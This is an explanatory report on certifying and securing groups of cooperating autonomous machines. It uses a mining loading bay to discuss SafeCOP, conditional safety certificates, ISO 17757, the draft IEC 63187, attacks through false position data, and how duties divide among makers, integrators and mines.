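A new vehicle can also make the arrangement unsafe. Suppose the mine hires a replacement loader with excellent position data. The old loader's antenna was at the rear, but the new one's is at the front, five metres from the rear. The truck still stops six metres from the antenna, which leaves at most one metre between the vehicles. Both vehicles have valid certificates, and nobody has modified the truck, so nothing prompts a new safety assessment.

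Certifying every combination is impractical. Ten types of machine can form 1,013 groups of two or more, including 45 pairs. Pop and colleagues report that certification can add 25 to 100 percent to the cost of developing a single system, and sometimes much more. IEC 61508 allows developers to assemble a safety case from separately assessed modules, which limits the rework after a change. But somebody has to combine the modules, and the makers may be competitors who don't want to reveal how their machines work.

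The *SUCCESS Final Technical Report* (SUCCESS Project Team, 2020) describes a similar problem at a quarry where Volvo planned to use driverless electric haulers. Safety standards for single machines assume a driver, and analysts may rate a hazard lower because the driver can press the emergency stop. A driverless hauler has nobody on board to press it. Collision avoidance on each hauler does not fully solve the problem, because a hauler may enter a crowded loading area too fast to stop in time.

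The team proposed geofences, virtual boundaries that software can move or switch on and off, for example to admit only one hauler to the loading point. It tried its ideas in Volvo's operator-training simulators, using one normal scenario and two with faults. Geofences would help in the mine's loading bay too, but they also rely on position data, so a false position could put a truck on the wrong side of the boundary.

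### What SafeCOP proposed

SafeCOP ran from 2016 to 2019 with 28 partners in six European countries and a budget of about €11 million. It assumed that no single manufacturer has authority over the design of a cooperating group or is responsible for its safety. Pop and colleagues also expected that designers could not foresee many of the situations such a group would meet. They therefore proposed to restrict what the group may do and to monitor it during operation, so that it stays within the conditions the safety evidence covers.

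Each maker would write a safety case for the shared function, using full evidence about its own machine and whatever evidence the others were willing to publish. This "conditional safety case" would hold only while the other machines meet certain demands. In the mine, the truck's maker could demand a position accurate to within 1 metre without seeing the loader's software.

Software called a runtime manager checks the conditions. Before cooperation starts, it confirms that the machines have compatible versions of the shared function and that their settings are within agreed limits. During operation, it checks whether any conditions have been broken. *Wireless Communication Technologies for Safe Cooperative Cyber Physical Systems* (Balador, Kouba and colleagues, 2018) explains how it distinguishes two kinds of failure. The manager attributes a failure to the machine's surroundings if an assumption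 no longer holds, and to the machine itself if all the assumptions hold but the machine does not behave as promised. An attack from outside could therefore look like an ordinary problem with the surroundings, and an investigator would need more information to recognise it.

When the manager detects a failure, it switches off the cooperative function and moves the group to a degraded mode. The truck might wait outside the bay until a person directs it in. Designers must develop this mode separately for each application, and Pop and colleagues warn that simply stopping is often inappropriate. The manager also must coordinate the machines' reactions, since a truck that stops while the loader keeps reversing is still in danger.

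The manager needs protection from the less critical software around it. AUTOSAR, a software platform for cars, separates critical software from less critical software, but ROS, a common platform for robots, did not when Pop and colleagues wrote. They planned to develop the missing mechanisms.

They also suggested provisional certificates. A group of products might at first be allowed to operate only in a laboratory, and the makers could extend the permission as the monitor collected evidence of safe operation. This makes sense for wear and unexpected traffic, but a year without incidents is weak evidence that the group could withstand an attack.

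### SafeCOP's demonstrators and proposals

The project chose five applications:

- two robots that move a hospital bed together
- boats that cooperate to measure the depth of a harbour
- a convoy of vehicles that warns those behind when one loses control
- roadside weather stations that exchange data with passing vehicles
- traffic lights that advise drivers on speed, combined with video detection of dangerous events

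The hospital robots show why cooperation can be hard to avoid. According to Balador and colleagues, one small robot attaches to each end of the bed, and neither can see far. Cameras in the corridors extend their view, so each robot depends on the other, the cameras and the wireless network to move safely.

At the final review in Trondheim in May 2019, the partners demonstrated autonomous vessels live, and the reviewers encouraged them to apply for a second project (CISTER's *Another Successful Industry-Driven Project delivered* (2019)). The demonstration showed that the vessels can cooperate, but it gave much less evidence of how often they would fail. The official summary, CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 3*, counts 68 scientific publications and lists planned commercial uses, including farm robots and harbour surveys. It reports no measurements from the demonstrators, such as how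 often the runtime manager missed a fault or stopped a machine unnecessarily. The project placed its evaluation in a separate report.

Security seems to have lost priority during the project. Pop and colleagues called it an important concern and wanted a safety layer that would protect messages against deliberate alteration as well as accidents. The final summary describes security as "a secondary concern", although the partners developed a combined safety and security layer.

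The partners submitted proposals to certification authorities and standards committees, according to CORDIS's *Standardised safety assurance is on the horizon for infinite possibilities of interconnectivity*. The article does not name the committees or report that any adopted a proposal.

### Certificates that depend on other machines

Fraunhofer IESE, a German research institute, has worked for more than ten years on a similar idea called conditional safety certificates, or ConSerts. Schneider, Reich and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems*, explain how a machine-readable certificate can offer several guarantees, each tied to different demands on other machines. In the loading bay it would work like this:

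1. During development, the loader's maker works out what the loader can guarantee about its position data. The truck's maker works out what data the truck needs for each way of operating.
2. A safety expert, an independent organisation or an authority checks the arguments and issues the certificates.
3. When the truck approaches the bay, the loader determines which of its guarantees currently hold and sends them to the truck.
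4. The truck compares them with its demands and chooses the best way of operating that they allow.
5. Both machines keep monitoring their conditions. If the loader withdraws a guarantee, the truck chooses again.

The comparison uses simple yes-or-no logic. The truck may use the shorter clearance only if the error is small enough and the data are recent enough and the loader's maker built the position function to the required SIL. An illustrative certificate for the truck might contain three options:

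| What the loader guarantees | What the truck does |
|---|---|
| Error up to 1 m, data up to 0.5 s old, SIL 2 | Stops 6 m from the reported position |
| Error up to 3 m, data up to 2 s old, SIL 2 | Stops 12 m from the reported position |
| Anything less, or no certificate | Waits outside the bay |

The original loader's position function was built for a map and has no SIL, so the truck would wait outside. The mine would lose production until somebody improved the loader, but the mismatch would no longer cause a collision.

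The hired loader with its antenna at the front might still pass, because the certificates would reveal that problem only if their format included the antenna's location. The machines can check only the properties that their makers thought to describe, and the makers need a common format to describe them. Schneider and colleagues consider the lack of common formats and protocols a significant obstacle.

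Changing from one option to another can also be dangerous. If the loader's accuracy drops when the truck is six metres away, the truck may be closer than the new clearance allows. The loader would then have to stop reversing until the truck had backed off, so the loader's certificate should include that reaction.

#### Who leads the group

SafeCOP assumed that no one has overall responsibility, whereas Schneider and colleagues want one system to organise each cooperation and take responsibility for its safety while it lasts. In their example, a baler controls the speed and steering of the tractor pulling it and may also use another company's sensors. They assume the manufacturers have agreed that the baler's maker is responsible for the whole operation. That maker analyses hazards such as unwanted acceleration, deals with causes inside the baler in the usual way, and places demands on the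 tractor or sensors to address causes there.

This is a better basis for assigning blame after an accident. If the truck led the cooperation in the loading bay, its maker would have to show that the demands were strict enough, and the loader's maker would have to show that its guarantees were true. But a truck can belong to two groups at once. It may be following the loader's movements while also in a convoy whose leader commands it to clear the tunnel. The makers would need to agree in advance which command takes priority.

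#### Adjusting to the current risk

Conditional certificates are part of what Schneider and colleagues call dynamic risk management. The machines continuously assess what they can do safely and how dangerous the situation is, then adjust their behaviour. For example, a truck with a failed sensor might finish its trip slowly if the tunnel is empty but stop if people are nearby. A conventional design would have to assume that people could always be nearby.

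The main benefit is productivity, because the machines no longer always have to prepare for the worst case. Schneider and colleagues think developers can build the certificate checks to a high safety standard with familiar methods. The risk assessment is harder because it may use AI to predict what people and vehicles will do, and it is still unclear whether safety measures for such models can be as effective as those for ordinary software. Schneider and colleagues therefore want a simple, conventional safeguard to back up the AI.

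The same flexibility gives an attacker something new to manipulate. If a truck can adjust its clearance, a false guarantee could make it reduce the gap from 12 metres to six, and a false report that the tunnel is empty could make it drive faster. Always keeping 12 metres wastes space but prevents radio messages from reducing the clearance. The mine could limit the damage by fixing a minimum clearance and a maximum speed that no message can change.

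### When one member is compromised

Schneider and colleagues focus on failures and uncertainty and do not analyse a group in which an attacker controls a member. Balador and colleagues point out that most security work protects the information travelling through a network, but cooperating machines also need to establish whether they can trust the services and users it comes from.

Authentication would solve part of the problem. The organisation that issues the loader's certificate would sign it digitally, so that nobody could change "3 metres" to "1 metre" unnoticed. The loader would also need a secret key of its own, because a stranger could otherwise copy the signed certificate and send it from another radio.

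Revocation means declaring a certificate or key invalid before it expires. The mine could revoke one loader's key after a theft, while the certifier could revoke the certificate for a whole model after discovering a design error. Neither measure is enough for every attack:

| Attack on the loading bay | Authentication | Revocation | What else would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger's radio imitates the loader | Stops it | Not needed | – |
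| A thief uses the loader's stolen key | Does not stop it | Stops it once the mine knows | Hardware from which the key is hard to copy |
| An intruder changes the loader's software | Does not stop it | Stops it once somebody notices | Protected hardware that reports which software is running |
| A false positioning signal misleads an unaltered loader | Does not stop it | Little help | A separate measurement by the truck |

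In the last two cases, the loader may send a valid certificate and a correctly authenticated message containing a false position. The runtime manager will detect a jump of 20 metres in a second, but it may not detect the attack if the attacker changes the reported position gradually and keeps every value within the permitted range.

A separate measurement is the strongest protection because it does not rely on the loader's data. If the truck's own short-range radar, which works in dust, detects an object 8 metres ahead while the loader reports 28 metres, the truck should stop. However, the makers have to pay for this second sensor, which reduces the savings from sharing data.

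Revocation also has to reach the trucks, and an attacker who can jam the radio could block the message that revokes the loader's key. Permissions that expire quickly are one answer. If each permission lasts 24 hours, a truck that misses the revocation may trust a compromised loader for up to a day. Reducing the period to one hour limits that exposure, but then any network failure longer than an hour could leave the trucks waiting outside the bay.

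Someone must also decide who may revoke a permission. If every maker can, an intruder in one maker's office could halt the mine, but if only the certifier can, the mine may have to wait until the certifier's office opens. The mine should at least be able to exclude any vehicle from its own groups immediately, whatever the certifier decides later.

### ISO 17757 and driverless mining machines

ISO 17757 is the published standard closest to the mine's situation. It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous machines in earth-moving and mining, above and below ground, and the systems and infrastructure around them. ISO published the second edition in July 2019 and confirmed it as current in 2024, according to ISO's *Earth-moving machinery and mining* (2019).

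ISO's *Earth-moving machinery and mining* (2017, first edition) covers subjects including positioning, digital maps, object detection, task planning, communications and access to the area where the machines work. This is a wider scope than a safety standard for one truck would have, and the clause on positioning would give the makers of the machines in the loading bay a reason to discuss accuracy. For machines built to it, the standard takes precedence over more general machine-safety standards where their requirements differ.

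The standard devotes little space to security. According to ISO's contents list, the 2019 edition has one subclause called "Cyber security", which takes up less than a page of the 47-page document. Another clause covers permissions and security for the area where the machines operate. The 2017 edition had two consecutive subclauses called "Communication security", which the 2019 edition renamed "Communication integrity" and "Cyber security".

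ISO 17757 covers remote control only when it is part of an autonomous system. Otherwise, remote control has its own standard, ISO 15817. The mine's vehicles can switch between autonomous and remote operation, so the mine has to find out which standard covers each mode. Western Australia's code of practice for mobile autonomous mining also excludes ordinary remote-controlled systems, as well as remote operations centres, although parts of it may be relevant when a remotely driven machine can also take control itself (WorkSafe WA (2025)). An attacker in a remote operations centre could affect every vehicle at once, so a mine that follows this code needs separate rules for the centre.

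### The draft IEC 63187

IEC 63187 addresses systems built from other systems more directly, but only for defence programmes. Inge and Williams (2023), in *IEC 63187*, explain that military systems often combine parts that come from different suppliers, follow different standards and are at different stages of their lives. They argue that existing safety standards suit single organisations and focus on failures of individual parts, so they miss important behaviour that arises only when the parts interact.

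The draft of part 1 applies the same process at each level of a system. An organisation sets safety objectives for the whole, derives requirements for the parts and passes these to suppliers, who may use other standards to build the parts. The draft also has provisions on who owns each hazard. At the loading bay, the organisation would start with "the loader and the truck must not collide" and derive from that how accurate the position data must be. The mine's two makers started with their own products and never derived that requirement.

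The scope of IEC's draft *Systems engineering* (2025) covers malevolent and unauthorised actions relevant to the safety objectives at every stage of the life cycle, which is broader than the scope of the third edition of IEC 61508-1. However, the draft calls for "consideration" of such actions, and no heading in its contents list mentions security. An organisation would probably still need IEC 62443 to choose its countermeasures.

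The vote on the draft closed on 28 November 2025, and a catalogue entry for the European version lists 4 April 2027 as the publication date. The German edition was still a draft in August 2026 (DIN, *Systems engineering*, 2026).

A mine could use the method without waiting for a civilian version, but it works best when one customer, such as a defence ministry, buys the whole system and can impose requirements on every supplier. A mine that hires a loader for two weeks has less influence over the loader's design.

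### Dividing the duties

Mining companies and their suppliers have begun to describe this division themselves. The Global Mining Guidelines Group's *Guideline for Applying System Safety in Mining* (2023) distinguishes between the supplier's safety case and the mine operator's. The supplier can explain what its product does, but only the operator knows the tunnels, the traffic and the people. The guideline also covers cybersecurity and access management, and sets out an upgrade procedure in which suppliers, integrators and operators exchange information, analyse the effects and test the result. The guideline is voluntary. Its chapter on safety cases does not include a separate case for the integrator, whose work matters most when the products come from different makers.

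For the loading bay, a workable division would be:

| Event | Makers | Integrator | Mine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation begins | State what each machine guarantees and demands | Compares the statements and analyses the hazards of the group | Sets speeds, areas and rules for people on foot |
| A vehicle joins | Supply the same information for it | Repeats the comparison and tests the new combination | Keeps the vehicle out of the group until the tests are complete |
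| A maker updates software | Explain what has changed | Checks whether any guarantee is different | Approves the installation |
| Somebody finds a vulnerability | Identify the affected guarantees and provide a fix | Finds out which other machines rely on them | Decides whether work can continue |

If the mine buys machines separately and hires no integrator, it has to do the integrator's work itself. A small operator may not have engineers who can judge whether a position function is good enough for another machine's brakes. It could pay one of the makers to make that judgment, but that maker would need information from its competitor.

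The mine also has to keep the machines' instructions in line with its own rules. Mining Magazine's *GMG warns of autonomous mine safety conflicts*, citing an earlier guideline by the same group, reports that an autonomous vehicle needs its operating procedures in code and will not understand their purpose as a person would. If the mine changes a rule about who may enter the loading bay, it can brief a human driver, but somebody has to reprogram an autonomous truck.

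This division of responsibility is most likely to fail when someone finds a new vulnerability. Suppose a researcher discovers that anyone on the mine's network can change the position the loader reports. The loader's maker may consider this a minor flaw because, in its own analysis, the position is only used for a map. The same flaw could cause a fatal accident involving the truck, but the truck's maker may not hear about it.

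European law may not close this gap. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, the loader's maker must warn the authorities and the loader's users about an exploited flaw. Those users include the mine but not the truck's maker, so the mine or its integrator has to pass the warning on. Draft EN 50742 does not assign that job to anyone, since its scope ends at each machine's interfaces.

The mine should act first, because it can reduce the danger the same day. It can exclude the loader from the group and make the trucks wait outside the bay while a person directs the loading. The loader's maker then prepares a fix, the truck's maker checks whether its own demands were strict enough, and the integrator tests the two machines together before the mine lets them cooperate again. The mine needs an up-to-date list of which machines rely on the loader's position, or it would have to stop every vehicle that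 might rely on it.
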